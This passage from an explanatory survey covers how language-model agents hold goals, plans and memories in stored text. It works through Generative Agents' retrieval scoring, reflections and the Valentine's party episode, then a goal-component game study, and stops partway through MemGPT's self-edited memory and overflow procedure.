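# Language-Model Agents Whose Plans and Objectives Live in Stored Text

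## What it means for an agent's goal to live in stored text

A language-model agent is a computer program that repeatedly calls a language model and carries out what the model writes, for example by sending an email or running code. Some of these agents keep their memories, plans, objectives or skills in ordinary text files or databases. The program feeds passages from these files back into the model when they become relevant, without changing the model itself. The usual examples are three systems from 2023: Generative Agents, a simulated town of characters with written memories; MemGPT, in which the model edits its own memory; and Voyager, which builds up a library of programs for playing the video game Minecraft. All three stay on a course of action for far longer than a single model call lasts. Whether that amounts to a goal, and whether such a goal could arise from memory alone, depends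 on what the files contain and what the model itself contributes.

### Why the model carries nothing over

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its *weights*, and a fixed procedure for applying them to text. Training sets the weights. When a program later calls the model, it supplies some text, and the procedure computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the tokens so far, written P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁). The program draws a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. None of this changes the weights, so a second call starts from the same weights as the first, with whatever text the program supplies this time.

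In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) call language models "stateless" for this reason. Commercial services work the same way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells developers to send the full conversation history with each request because its interface keeps none by default. A chat is therefore a series of separate calls, each with a longer transcript than the last. An older edition of Anthropic's documentation, *Messages examples*, noted that developers can make up the model's earlier turns. The model has no private record to check them against, so anyone who can edit the transcript can change the history the agent works from.

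A model's *context* is the text it receives on a single call. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines it as the set of tokens included when sampling from the model. Context has a maximum length. An agent that works for a week will usually produce more text than fits, so something outside the model must store the rest and control how much of it returns to the context.

### The program around the model

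The *scaffold* is the ordinary program that builds each context, runs the model's outputs, and reads and writes the files. The *text store* is the files or databases that sit outside the model's weights and survive from one call to the next. *Retrieval* is choosing which stored items go into a given context. A simple scaffold loads one whole file every time, while a more elaborate one ranks thousands of entries by how recent they are or how closely their meaning matches the current task.

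Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that separates these parts. It calls the loop around the model the "harness". The service keeps a log of everything that has happened, the "session", outside both the harness and the context. If the harness crashes, the service starts a new one, which fetches the log and resumes from the last event, so nothing in the old harness needs to survive. The weights are the same before and after, but the log is what allows this particular job to continue.

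Most of a long log never reaches the model. When the context fills up, the scaffold may use *compaction*, which replaces older text with a shorter summary. The engineers warn that it is hard to know which tokens later steps will need, and that the system can recover the original text only if it has stored it. Compaction can drop or reword a sentence that states a goal, just as it can any other sentence.

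Anthropic's *Memory tool* is a current example of a small text store. The model cannot access the disk directly, so it writes a request to view, create, edit or delete a file, and the developer's application performs the operation and returns the result as text. When the tool is on, the prompt automatically includes an instruction to check the memory directory before doing anything else and to assume that the context might disappear at any moment. The model therefore consults its memory at least partly because Anthropic wrote an instruction telling it to.

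### One turn of the loop

Suppose that on Monday a user, Anna, asks an agent to renew her library book on Friday. The model writes a note and the scaffold saves it. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format that suits such a note. Each "pending intention" has an identifier, an objective, an optional activation condition, a marker for "once" or "recurring", and pointers to the observations that support it. Anna's note would have the objective "renew the library book", the condition "it is Friday", the marker "once" and a pointer to her Monday message.

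On Friday morning the note does nothing until something triggers a call, say a timer in the scaffold. Then the loop runs:

1. The scaffold observes. It collects the date and any new messages.
2. It retrieves, searching the store for items that bear on those observations, and finds the note, Anna's original message and a program for using the library's website.
3. It builds the context from a fixed prompt that describes the agent's job, the retrieved items, the morning's observations and a list of permitted actions.
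4. It calls the model, which outputs a request to run the renewal program.
5. It acts by running the program, and the library's site returns a new due date.
6. It writes back, adding the renewal to the log and taking the note off the pending list.

The goal can fail at any of these points. If the search misses the note, the model's output on Friday will be the same as if Anna had never asked. If the scaffold doesn't retire the note, Saturday's call may renew the book again. The model must also act on the note at the right time. An email on Wednesday about the library's opening hours might well cause the search to return the note, but the model should wait.

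Bei and colleagues built their system around this gap between recalling an intention and recognising the moment for it, and the gap appears wide in their results. With a Claude Haiku model, adding ordinary retrieval raised the share of due tasks that the agent carried out from 48 to 57 per cent, but also raised the false-alarm rate from 57.5 to 75 per cent. Their own design, which separately assesses whether the present moment calls for action, reached 64 per cent with a false-alarm rate of 7.5 per cent. The model's weights stayed fixed throughout. The exact margin deserves some caution because the developers were testing their own system.

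The test they used comes from *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026). An agent goes through a simulated week of 80 steps, choosing an everyday activity at each one while watching for the right moment to carry out each of 81 deferred tasks. In one variant, the scaffold carries a written to-do ledger forward from step to step. Averaged over eight models, the ledger raised the main score, which penalises both missed tasks and false alarms, only from 60.0 to 62.8 per cent. It did cut actions at the wrong moment from 199 to 134. On tasks announced one day and due on another, which most resemble Anna's book, the success rate fell from 44.6 to 37.5 per cent. With seven such tasks and eight models, that is a difference of four tasks, too few to show that ledgers do harm, but one might have expected writing things down to help more.

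### What a store can hold

Five kinds of item turn up in these stores, and the library agent could have any of them.

| Kind of item | Example |
|---|---|
| Record of an event | "Monday, 10:14: Anna asked for a renewal on Friday." |
| Reflection | "Anna often forgets due dates." |
| Plan | "Friday, 9:00: open the library's site, log in, renew, send Anna the new date." |
| Skill | A working program that logs in and renews a book |
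| Statement of a goal | "Keep Anna's loans from going overdue." |

A *reflection* is a general conclusion that the model draws from stored records and that the scaffold then stores. A *plan* describes future actions, and the model reads it in later calls and may revise it. A skill is a program that has worked before, and a *skill library* indexes skills by description so that the agent can find and reuse them.

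A store can hold any of these without the others. An agent with only the renewal program could renew any book in the building but would have no reason to renew this one. An agent with only the plan could follow the steps until the library redesigned its website, and then nothing in the store would show what the steps were for. With only the log, a capable model might work out from Monday's entry that a renewal is due, but the agent would then be inferring the goal afresh on each call, not storing it. A large memory is therefore not evidence of a stored goal. Bei and colleagues rule out goals inferred from the log by design. In their system, an objective counts as outstanding only while it belongs to the set of pending intentions, whatever the historical record contains.

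Much of the literature classifies stored items using terms from psychology. Sumers and colleagues took these terms from cognitive architectures, older AI programs that imitated the organisation of human thought, and in particular from one called Soar. *Working memory* holds what the agent needs for the current decision, *episodic memory* holds past experience, *semantic memory* holds knowledge about the world and the agent itself, and *procedural memory* holds knowledge of how to act. Event records are episodic, reflections are semantic and skills are procedural, so Sumers and colleagues class Generative Agents as having episodic and semantic memory and Voyager as having procedural memory.

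The scheme Sumers and colleagues propose has no separate long-term memory for goals. They list an agent's active goals under working memory, as information carried over from the previous decision, and divide procedural memory into explicit knowledge in the agent's code and implicit knowledge in the model's weights. They point out that episodic and semantic memory may start out empty, but a designer has to supply the initial code, without which the agent cannot run.

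Usage has since shifted. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, find the old split between long-term and short-term memory too coarse and sort by function into *factual*, *experiential* and *working* memory. They also sort by where the memory resides: *token-level* memory consists of separate units that one can inspect and edit, *parametric* memory lies in the weights, and *latent* memory lies in the model's internal states. A text store is token-level memory. Their formula for an agent's choice of action is

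aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ, Q)

where oₜ is the current observation, mₜ is what the agent has retrieved from memory, π is the policy that turns these inputs into an action, and Q is the task specification, such as a user's instruction or a description of a goal. Q enters separately from memory, and the survey treats it as normally fixed for the length of a task. That is a fair picture of most agents. For a goal to come from memory, some of the work that the formula assigns to Q would have to pass to mₜ.

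### Standing goals

A *standing goal* is an objective that guides an agent's behaviour across many separate calls without a person restating it each time. Unless training has put the objective into the weights, the scaffold has to restate it or supply text from which the model can infer it. A stored sentence that no call retrieves, or that doesn't affect the outputs when retrieved, does not guide behaviour and so is not a standing goal.

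Anna's errand is a minimal example of a goal held in stored text. She asks once, the note affects several later calls, and the errand is finished on Friday. "Keep Anna's loans from going overdue" is a fuller example because it has no end date and leads to new errands as she borrows new books.

*Agents in the Large* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that organise their work around one bounded task from agents that manage conditions across tasks. An agent that works for many hours, keeps a long-term memory and reuses its skills is still an "agent in the small" if all of that serves its current task. An "agent in the large" also takes on "lifecycle tasks", which maintain the conditions that later tasks will depend on. Preparing a report is a bounded task, but correcting a preference that should govern all future reports is a lifecycle task, whether the user or the agent starts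 it. By the same criterion, renewing Anna's book is a bounded task even if the agent proposes it, while repairing the renewal program after the library changes its website is a lifecycle task.

The main example from Dou and colleagues is a software project on a shared computing cluster. The project is about to move to a new kind of training run, which the agent's existing monitoring procedures don't suit. An agent with a good memory has the project's whole history available, but that history doesn't prompt any work on the procedures unless a later task retrieves it. Dou and colleagues therefore add components that detect such changes and turn them into tasks. They argue from a worked example and report no measurements for it, though the point about memory also applies to the library agent. The statement "keep Anna's loans from going overdue" has no effect unless some part of the program searches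 for loans, and a designer has usually written that part.

### Three claims in "from memory alone"

The phrase "a goal from memory alone" can mean three different things, and an agent may satisfy one of them while failing the others.

The *persistence claim* is that the goal lasts only because the text lasts. An experimenter could test this on the library agent by deleting the note on Wednesday, along with every other copy, including Monday's log entry, any summary left by compaction and any reflection that mentions the errand. If the book then goes unrenewed on Friday, that is evidence for the claim, and if the agent renews it anyway, that is evidence against. The experimenter could also change "renew" to "return" in the note and see whether the agent returns the book. The claim is only that the text is necessary for the goal, so it is compatible with Liu and Gabriel's finding that agents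 with a ledger still missed most of the tasks that ran from one day to another.

The *origin claim* is that the goal's content arose in the agent's own memory and that no designer, user or fixed prompt put it there. The claim is false of Anna's errand, because Anna supplied that goal. To test the claim, one would trace an objective back to the call that first produced it and examine that call's context. It would support the claim if no instruction states or plainly implies the objective, and if the objective changes when the same agent starts over with different experiences. The claim fails if the same objective appears whatever the experiences, or if the objective paraphrases a line of the prompt. Many real cases will fall in between. Suppose the agent logs three fines and stores a new resolution to check due dates every morning. No person wrote that resolution, but if the fixed prompt assigns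 the agent to look after Anna's errands, the resolution is only a means to an end that came from outside. The system of Bei and colleagues requires an outside source, since a new intention must cite an observation and rest on an explicit instruction or a well-supported need of the user.

The *sufficiency claim* is that stored text produces goal-directed behaviour without relying on dispositions trained into the weights. A file does nothing without a model, so the version worth testing is weaker. It holds that the model's particular training hardly matters, and that any competent text predictor would pursue whatever goal the store contains. Researchers can test this by swapping the model while keeping the store and the scaffold the same. Similar behaviour across differently trained models would support the claim, and large differences would count against it.

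Liu and Gabriel's comparison comes close to that test. With the same ledger scaffold, GPT-5.4 scored 73.5 per cent and the much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 47.8. Adding the ledger raised Mistral Small's score by about eleven points and lowered Mistral Large's by almost nine. The weights clearly affect what a written intention achieves. But these models differ in ability as well as disposition, and a weak model that is disposed to act on its notes may still miss Friday's renewal because it loses track of the date. A better comparison would give the same store to two equally skilled models, only one of them trained to follow instructions, and check whether both renew the book.

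## How Generative Agents store memories, reflections and daily plans

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) puts 25 characters in a simulated village called Smallville, which resembles the computer game The Sims. The characters live through whole days, and the scaffold stores almost everything they do and see. One language model, the gpt-3.5-turbo version of ChatGPT, generates the behaviour of all of them, so the pharmacist and the music student differ only in the text that the scaffold supplies.

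Each character begins as a paragraph that the researchers wrote. John Lin's paragraph describes his job at the pharmacy, his family and his opinions of the neighbours. The scaffold splits the paragraph at the semicolons and stores each phrase as a separate memory. Most of these memories are plain facts, but one of John's is that he is always looking for ways to make it easier for customers to get their medication, which is close to a standing goal. Descriptions of John looking for something or a neighbour inviting him to a party are shorthand for text that the model produces and the game engine acts out. Park and colleagues use the same shorthand and say they do not mean to imply that the characters have genuine agency.

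### The memory stream

Each character's text store is a database called the *memory stream*. Each record contains a description in English, the time it was created and the time the scaffold last retrieved it. Most records are *observations* of what the character does or what happens nearby. For example, the memory stream of Isabella Rodriguez, who works at Hobbs Cafe, might include observations that she is setting out pastries, that Maria Lopez is studying for a chemistry test over coffee, and that the refrigerator is empty. The memory stream also contains the character's reflections and plans.

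An agent's list of records soon outgrows the model's context window, and most of it has no bearing on any particular decision. Summarising the whole list works badly. When the agent Isabella was asked what she was passionate about these days and answered from such a summary, she mentioned collaborations, projects and keeping the café clean. She mentioned making people feel welcome and planning events such as a Valentine's Day party when she answered from a few selected records instead. The scaffold therefore scores every record on recency, importance and relevance, and selects those with the highest scores.

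*Recency* is 0.995ʰ, where h is the number of game hours since the scaffold last retrieved the record. A record last retrieved one game day ago still has a recency of 0.89. Recency takes almost six game days to fall to one half, about three times the length of the simulation.

*Importance* is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when the scaffold creates the record. The scaffold prompts the model to rate how "poignant" the memory is likely to be, with brushing one's teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as an example of a 10. The model rated cleaning a room 2 and asking a crush on a date 8. Because the scale measures emotional weight, an errand that a goal depends on, such as buying napkins for a party, would presumably get a low rating.

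*Relevance* measures how close the record is in meaning to a query, which is a text describing the current situation or question. A language model converts each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The scaffold then computes the cosine similarity of the record's embedding v and the query's embedding q:

cos(v, q) = (v · q) / (|v| |q|)

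These measures have different ranges, so the scaffold rescales each one across the stored records. The lowest value becomes 0, the highest becomes 1, and any other value x becomes (x − min) / (max − min). The final score is a weighted sum in which Park and colleagues set all the weights to 1:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The scaffold puts the top-scoring records into the context until the space runs out.

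### Two questions for Isabella

Suppose Isabella's memory stream holds only three records and the context has room for one. A customer asks what is happening at the café this week. The values in this example are invented.

| Record | Hours since last retrieval | Importance | Similarity to the question | Score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for the Valentine's party | 24 | 8 | 0.80 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.00 |
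| "Setting out pastries" | 1 | 2 | 0.70 | 1 + 0.14 + 0.67 = 1.81 |
| "The refrigerator is empty" | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.91 + 0 + 0 = 0.91 |

The plan scores highest, so the model can mention the party. If the customer instead asks what there is to eat, the ages and importance ratings stay the same, but the similarities become 0.50 for the plan, 0.80 for the pastries and 0.55 for the refrigerator. The pastries then score 2.14, the refrigerator 1.08 and the plan 1.00. Unless another part of the prompt mentions the party, the customer will leave without an invitation, even though the plan requires inviting customers.

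An intention in this store guides a model call only if it is retrieved for that call. The retrieval score measures whether a record resembles the present situation, but not whether it is time to act on that record. Bei and colleagues designed their system to address this limitation.

The formula measures recency from a memory's last retrieval, so a plan becomes easier to find after one call retrieves it and harder to find the longer it then goes without being retrieved. If the scaffold had retrieved the party plan an hour earlier, the plan would have scored 2.00 even on the question about food.

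The rescaling also makes each score depend on the other records in the store. Suppose the food example had a fourth record, unrelated to the party, that was two days old with importance 1 and similarity 0.50. That record would score zero, but because it would be the oldest, the party plan's rescaled recency would rise from 0 to 0.48. The plan's total score would rise to 1.48, moving it above the refrigerator record, which has 1.12.

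When retrieval finds records about the party, the model can use them in several ways. In the Stanford lecture *Architecting Generative Agents*, Park (2024) showed three records relevant to the question of what Isabella is excited about: she is planning the party, ordering decorations and researching ideas. From these the model can produce a plan to decorate the café that afternoon, a trip to the grocery store for supplies, or the reflection that she enjoys organising events and making people feel welcome.

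### Reflections

That last sentence about Isabella is more general than anything she has observed. The scaffold produces such generalisations in a separate procedure, reflection, which starts when the importance ratings of the latest events add up to more than 150. At an average rating of 3, that would take about 50 events. In practice, the characters reflected two or three times a day.

To begin a round of reflection, the scaffold gives the model the 100 most recent records and asks for the three most salient high-level questions they could answer. For Klaus Mueller, a sociology student, the questions included what topic he is passionate about and what his relationship with Maria Lopez is. The scaffold uses each question as a retrieval query and collects the highest-scoring records, which can include earlier reflections. It then asks the model for five insights, each with the numbers of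 the statements that support it. One insight was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification, with four records as evidence. The scaffold stores each insight with pointers to its evidence, so an investigator can trace a reflection back to the events behind it. Because later rounds can build on earlier reflections, they form a tree with observations at the bottom and increasingly abstract statements above them.

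The pointers show which records the model cited, but Park and colleagues don't describe a step that checks whether those records justify the insight. A mistaken generalisation would go into the memory stream and could serve as evidence for later insights.

Reflections change some of the agents' choices. Klaus was asked to choose one acquaintance to spend an hour with. When he had only observations to draw on, he picked his dormitory neighbour Wolfgang because Wolfgang appeared in the most records, although the two only passed each other in the corridor. When he also had reflections about his own devotion to research and Maria's, he picked Maria. These reflections describe what the two people are like without stating an objective, and the model infers from this what Klaus would want.

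### Text that skips retrieval

A description of the character can have more influence than any single memory, because part of it doesn't have to be selected for the context. Many of the prompts open with a paragraph that summarises the character. It gives the name, age and innate traits, followed by three short summaries that the model writes after the scaffold searches the memory stream for the character's core characteristics, current daily occupation and feelings about recent progress in life. The scaffold repeats these searches at regular intervals and stores the result, so calls in between can reuse the same paragraph.

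The summary of Eddy Lin, John's son, shows how this can work for a goal. It gives his age as 19 and describes him as friendly, outgoing and hospitable. It then says he is studying music theory, is working on a composition for a class, and wants to dedicate more hours to it in the coming days. The plan the model wrote from this prompt set aside one o'clock to five for the composition. The model seems to have followed the sentence about more hours as it would an instruction, though Park and colleagues don't report what it would have planned without that sentence.

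A designer chooses the name, age and traits in the summary at the start, and these stay fixed. The rest depends on what the three searches return, and Park and colleagues expect the summary to change as new records accumulate. A character's reflection can therefore enter the summary and be included in many later calls. An experience that is not in the summary is included in a call only if it is retrieved for that call.

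The prompt used to decide how a character should react to events also includes a line on the character's current status, for instance that John is back home early from work. The paper doesn't describe how the scaffold keeps this line up to date. The update method matters for a standing goal, because an objective written into the status line would be in the prompt whatever retrieval returned.

### Plans for the day

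A model given only a character's background and the time of day can choose a sensible action at every moment and still produce an absurd day. Without plans, a student named Klaus ate lunch at noon, at 12:30 and again at 1:00.

The model plans each day from the summary paragraph and a summary of the day before. It first writes a broad outline in five to eight parts. Eddy's outline includes his morning routine at eight, classes at ten, composing at one, and then dinner, schoolwork and bed by eleven. The scaffold saves this plan in the memory stream and asks the model to break it down, first into hour-long activities and then into steps of five to fifteen minutes. Eddy's four hours of composing begin with brainstorming at one and include a break at four. The most detailed version of the plan includes a snack at 4:00, a short walk at 4:05 and ten minutes of tidying up from 4:50. Each entry has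 a place, a starting time and a duration. To save effort, the scaffold works out the fine detail only for the near future, because the later part of a plan often changes.

At each time step the character perceives its surroundings, and the scaffold prompts the model to choose whether the character should continue with its plan or react. Suppose John comes home and sees Eddy walking in the garden. The scaffold searches John's memory twice, once for his relationship with Eddy and once for what Eddy is doing. The searches show that Eddy is John's son, has been working on a composition for class and likes to walk while thinking about music. The model generates a possible reaction, in which John asks Eddy about the composition. The scaffold then rewrites John's plan from that moment on and generates the conversation line by line, with each speaker drawing on memories of the other.

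Plans can thus influence behaviour in two ways. They are records in the memory stream, so a search can retrieve them just as it can retrieve observations and reflections. They also form the schedule that the character follows by default. If the schedule has "attend the party" at five o'clock, the scaffold will reach that entry unless a reaction leads it to rewrite the afternoon's plan first. If the schedule doesn't mention the party, a stored invitation can still affect behaviour, but only if a search retrieves it at about the right time and the model changes the character's plan in response.

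### Isabella's party

The best-known episode in Smallville tested memory, reflection and planning together. Before the simulation began, the researchers gave Isabella the intent to hold a party at Hobbs Cafe from 5 to 7 p.m. on Valentine's Day. They also wrote into Maria's description that she had a crush on Klaus. Then they let the 25 characters interact for two full game days.

Isabella invited friends and customers to the party as she met them at the café and elsewhere. On the 13th she gathered materials and spent the afternoon decorating. When Maria came in, Isabella asked her to help, and Maria agreed. That night Maria invited Klaus to go with her, and he accepted. Five of the characters who had heard about the party, including Maria and Klaus, came to the café at five o'clock on the 14th.

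By the end of the simulation, 13 of the 25 characters, including Isabella, knew about the party. The researchers interviewed all 25 and, for each one who claimed to know, found the conversation that had passed on the news recorded in the memory stream, which showed that no one had made it up. News of another planted intention, Sam Moore's candidacy for mayor, spread from one character to eight in the same way.

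The seven agents who missed the Valentine's Day party are at least as informative as the five who came. Three cited conflicts. One of them, a painter named Rajiv Patel, said he was concentrating on an upcoming show and had no time to plan anything for Valentine's Day. The other four expressed interest in the party when the researchers asked, but had no plan to go on the day.

Park and colleagues don't say why these four made no plan, though the architecture suggests an explanation. An interview question about the party works well as a search query for the invitation, so the interview would bring the invitation into the context. The prompt that produces the day's schedule contains only the summary paragraph and a summary of the previous day, so an invitation missing from both would not be scheduled. If this is right, the four characters had the invitation in their stores throughout, but the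 calls that planned their day did not include it.

Retrieval can also find an agent's plan for an event but miss the record of hearing about the event. Tom Moreno, a colleague of John's at the pharmacy, for example, told an interviewer that he wasn't sure there was a Valentine's party, but that he needed to discuss the election with Isabella there if one was happening.

The party is good evidence that one stored intention can lead to two days of coordinated behaviour and that this process can easily fail, but much weaker evidence about how often either happens. The figures come from a single simulation, which took several days and cost thousands of dollars, and another run with the same starting text might have had ten guests or none. The paper also doesn't show how the party came up in Isabella's conversations, because it doesn't print her summary paragraph or status line. If either mentioned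 the party, the intention was present whenever she met a customer, so her persistence shows little about retrieval.

*Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, quotes Park as saying that his team designed nothing at a societal level. The researchers did not script the guest list, the decorating or Maria's invitation to Klaus, but they did supply the objective behind them, including the date, place and hours. A user can also add an objective later by speaking to a character as its "inner voice". When a user told John this way that he was going to run against Sam in the election, John decided to run and told his wife and son about his candidacy.

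### How Isabella became interested in literature

The party also had an unplanned effect on Isabella. The other characters responded to her invitations with ideas of their own, including a Shakespearean reading session and a professional networking event. These had little to do with the interests in her description, but she rarely turned them down. When an interviewer asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it and had been exploring ways to promote creativity and innovation in her community. Park and colleagues conclude that the other characters' interests had shaped hers over time.

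*Generative Agents* suggests that Isabella may go along with other characters' ideas because of *instruction tuning*, the additional training that teaches a language model to follow instructions. The same training seemed to make the characters overly polite. Mei Lin, for example, would greet her husband formally, ask about his day and end by saying it had been good talking to him as always. If instruction tuning is the cause, the model's trained tendency to cooperate would lead Isabella to accept suggestions. The scaffold stores those conversations, and the model later treats them as evidence of what she cares about, so the tendency would affect her later answers through the stored text.

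The explanation is plausible, but Park and colleagues didn't compare the tuned model with an untuned one. The retrieval score could also have contributed. When Isabella is asked about literature, a recent conversation about Shakespeare will rank highly, and a model that sees mostly such conversations in its context may well describe her as a lover of literature even if it has no special tendency to agree. Running the same memory stream with differently trained models would help to separate the two explanations. Park and colleagues also don't report that Isabella acted on her answer, for example by organising a reading or picking up a book.

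*Outwit, Outplay, Out-Generate*, by Thudium, Cimini and colleagues, later found a similar pattern with a stronger model, GPT-4. They adapted the architecture to a competitive game in which characters vote one another out. Characters instructed to disagree often did so in their first line, then drifted towards a compromise. The agreement went into memory and affected how characters saw each other afterwards, so they frequently changed their minds about who their allies were, which was a serious weakness in this game. This result makes it less likely that Isabella's case was a quirk of one early model, although GPT-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo came from the same company and had similar kinds of training.

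### What the interviews measured

To find out which parts of the architecture mattered, Park and colleagues ran a controlled study. At the end of a two-day simulation, they asked characters questions in five categories: knowledge of themselves, memory, plans, reactions to unexpected events, and reflections. A character might have to say what it would be doing at ten the next morning, or what it would do if its breakfast were burning. The full architecture answered each question, as did three versions without access to some or all of the memory stream. The researchers also paid crowdworkers to watch a replay of a character's life, look through its memories and answer in its voice.

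A hundred evaluators then watched a replay of one character's life, with access to its memory stream, and ranked the five answers to each of five questions from most to least believable. The researchers converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system for rating players of multiplayer games. A higher rating means that a condition's answers tended to rank above those of the other conditions.

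| What the answers could draw on | Rating |
|---|---|
| Observations, plans and reflections | 29.89 |
| Observations and plans | 26.88 |
| Observations only | 25.64 |
| A crowdworker playing the character | 22.95 |
| Nothing from the memory stream | 21.21 |

Every pairwise difference was statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version with no memory stream. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the crowdworkers were a low standard for comparison. They were not expert writers, and the researchers had four of the 25 sets of answers redone because the originals were incoherent or out of character.

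The study gives strong evidence that access to memory makes a character's answers more believable, but much less evidence about the effect of plans. Removing reflections lowers the rating by 3.01 points, removing plans as well lowers it by another 1.24, and removing observations too lowers it by a further 4.43. No condition removed plans alone, so the 1.24 points measure what plans add for a character without reflections. Plans might add more or less for a character that has them.

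Removing access to plans also left some of their influence in place, because every version answered from the memories that the full architecture had built up over the two days. A character without access to its plans could still read observations of what it had done while following them. Klaus might have no access to his plan to go to the library, but he would have plenty of records of being there. Park and colleagues used the same memories for every version because separate simulations would have diverged and become hard to compare. They point out that this probably understates the differences, since a character that had lived without plans would have formed different memories.

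For standing goals, the choice of measure matters more than any of these details. The evaluators judged whether an answer was believable, and a character can be believable while failing to pursue anything. Rajiv's excuse about his upcoming show is believable for a busy painter, and the four absentees who expressed interest in the party also gave believable answers. The questions about plans tested whether a character could say what it would be doing at a given time, but nobody scored whether it then did it. A study of goal pursuit would have to run the simulation many times, with and without the planning component, and count how often characters did what they set out to do.

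### Giving goals a place of their own

In the original architecture, an objective has no special status. Isabella's party is stored in the same list as her observations about pastries, and the same formula ranks both for retrieval. Later designers have tried giving goals a separate component. Thudium and colleagues did so in a game resembling the television show *Survivor*, in which contestants vote one another out until a single winner remains. Their game is a useful comparison because it kept most of the original architecture, including the memory stream, the reflections and the ranked retrieval.

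At the start of each round, the scaffold prompts the model to write goals for its character at three levels of priority. The prompt includes the rules of the game, a summary of the character, the reflections from the previous round, the goals from the last two rounds and scores for how far the character achieved them. The scaffold then includes the new goals in the prompt for choosing an action, whatever the situation is, whereas the Smallville scaffold retrieved an intention only if it resembled the situation. The scaffold is also more likely to retrieve memories that resemble the goals.

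Thudium and colleagues tested the goals component along with another, "impressions", in which a character keeps notes on what other contestants know and think. Each game had eight characters: two with neither component, two with goals, two with impressions and two with both. Over 23 games the four designs did about equally well (p = 0.48, so chance alone would produce differences at least this large almost half the time). That comparison left out characters who lost the first vote, which was close to random.

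A simpler task, in which pairs of characters searched a jungle for a hidden idol, gave a different result. Pairs with only goals finished faster than pairs with neither goals nor impressions (p = 0.04). No other difference was significant, including the one between pairs with both and pairs with neither. If writing down goals makes an agent search better, one would expect pairs with both to benefit too, unless the impressions interfered. Because only one of several comparisons was significant, and its p-value was just under the usual threshold of 0.05, the advantage needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

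The effect may be small partly because every character already had a goal. All of them received the rules in their context, so even those without the goals component were told what the game required. The component added intermediate aims, such as whom to approach and where to search, which a capable model may produce unprompted when it chooses an action. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding a written elaboration to the designer's objective, not the effect of having a goal at all.

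A character's fixed description made a clearer difference. In 17 games between three outgoing, confident characters and three aloof ones, the outgoing side won 82 per cent of the time. All six had both the goals and the impressions components, so they differed only in the personality the researchers had assigned. But when two outgoing characters played against four aloof ones, the outgoing pair won 7 of 21 games, the number expected by chance.

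Some of the play may come more from GPT-4's training than from anything in the stores. The prompts never named the television show *Survivor*, but they contained words such as "tribe" and "immunity idol", and characters sometimes quoted the show's slogan. Thudium and colleagues acknowledge that the model could have learned its strategies from the many online discussions of the show.

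## How MemGPT lets a model edit its own memory

In Smallville, the scaffold stores almost everything that happens, and a fixed formula selects the records for each prompt. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) gives much of this work to the model. The scaffold provides functions for writing, searching and rewriting the model's stored text, and runs those the model's output calls. An objective can therefore stay in the prompt for months if the model once wrote it in the text that the scaffold always includes, or drop out if the model never wrote it down.

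MemGPT copies a technique from operating systems. A computer has a small, fast main memory and a large, slow disk, and the operating system moves data between them so that programs appear to have more main memory than the machine has. In MemGPT, the context window corresponds to main memory and two databases correspond to the disk. GPT-4 originally had a window of 8,192 tokens, which Packer and colleagues estimate is enough for about 140 chat messages.

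### The prompt and the two databases

Every prompt has three parts. The *system instructions* come first and describe how the memory works and which functions are available. The model cannot change them. Next comes the *working context*, a fixed-size block of text that the model can rewrite only through function calls. Packer and colleagues intended it for important facts about the user and the agent's persona. The last part is a queue of recent messages, system warnings, and the inputs and outputs of function calls. Its first entry is a running summary of older messages that the scaffold has removed.

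MemGPT has two stores outside the prompt. *Recall storage* holds the full message history, and the scaffold automatically saves each incoming message and model output there. *Archival storage* holds texts of any length, such as notes the model writes or documents a user uploads.

The model moves text between these places by writing a function call, which the scaffold carries out, as with Anthropic's memory tool. The scaffold adds the result to the queue, including any error, such as when the model tries to add a line to a working context that is already full. Search results arrive a page at a time so that one large search can't overflow the window. When a search finds old messages in recall storage, the scaffold returns them to the back of the queue, next to the newest messages.

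### When the window fills up

MemGPT's overflow procedure is a form of compaction, with a warning beforehand and a complete record afterwards. Packer and colleagues give example thresholds as shares of the window. For 8,192 tokens they work out as follows:

- warning: 0.7 × 8,192 ≈ 5,734 tokens
- flush: 1.0 × 8,192 = 8,192 tokens
- amount evicted: 0.5 × 8,192 = 4,096 tokens

The MemGPT paper's estimate of 140 messages assumes 1,000 tokens of fixed text and 50 tokens per message. With those figures, the prompt passes the warning threshold at about the 95th message. The scaffold then adds a system message to the queue warning that older messages will soon be removed. That leaves room for roughly 49 more messages, during which the model can copy anything important into working context or archival storage.

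At about the 144th message, the scaffold flushes the queue. It removes roughly the 82 oldest messages and generates a new summary from them and the previous summary. The prompt shrinks to about 4,096 tokens plus the summary. If the summary is 200 tokens long, the next flush comes about 78 messages later.

Since each summary builds on the last, the procedure is recursive:

Sₖ = summarise(Sₖ₋₁, Eₖ)

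where Sₖ is the summary after the k-th flush and Eₖ is the batch of messages removed in that flush. A detail from the first batch has to survive every later rewriting to remain in the prompt. If each rewriting kept it with a probability of 0.9 (an invented figure), it would have slightly less than an even chance of surviving seven flushes.

### One request, three paths

Suppose a user's third message is "remind me to train for the marathon", and the conversation continues for weeks. The first flush removes this message from the queue. How the model handled the request before the flush determines what happens to it afterward.

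If the model writes "User is training for a marathon, remind them to train" into working context, that line appears in every later prompt until an edit removes it. Working context has limited space, and when it is full, the model has to shorten or replace something before it can add anything new. The scaffold doesn't protect a line about the marathon any more than a line about the user's favourite food.

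If the model puts the same sentence into archival storage, later prompts don't contain it unless the model searches for it. Smallville's scaffold searches a character's memory automatically. In MemGPT, the model has to output a search request with a query close enough in meaning to the note to retrieve it. A user's message about sore knees might lead to such a search, but a message about a recipe probably wouldn't.

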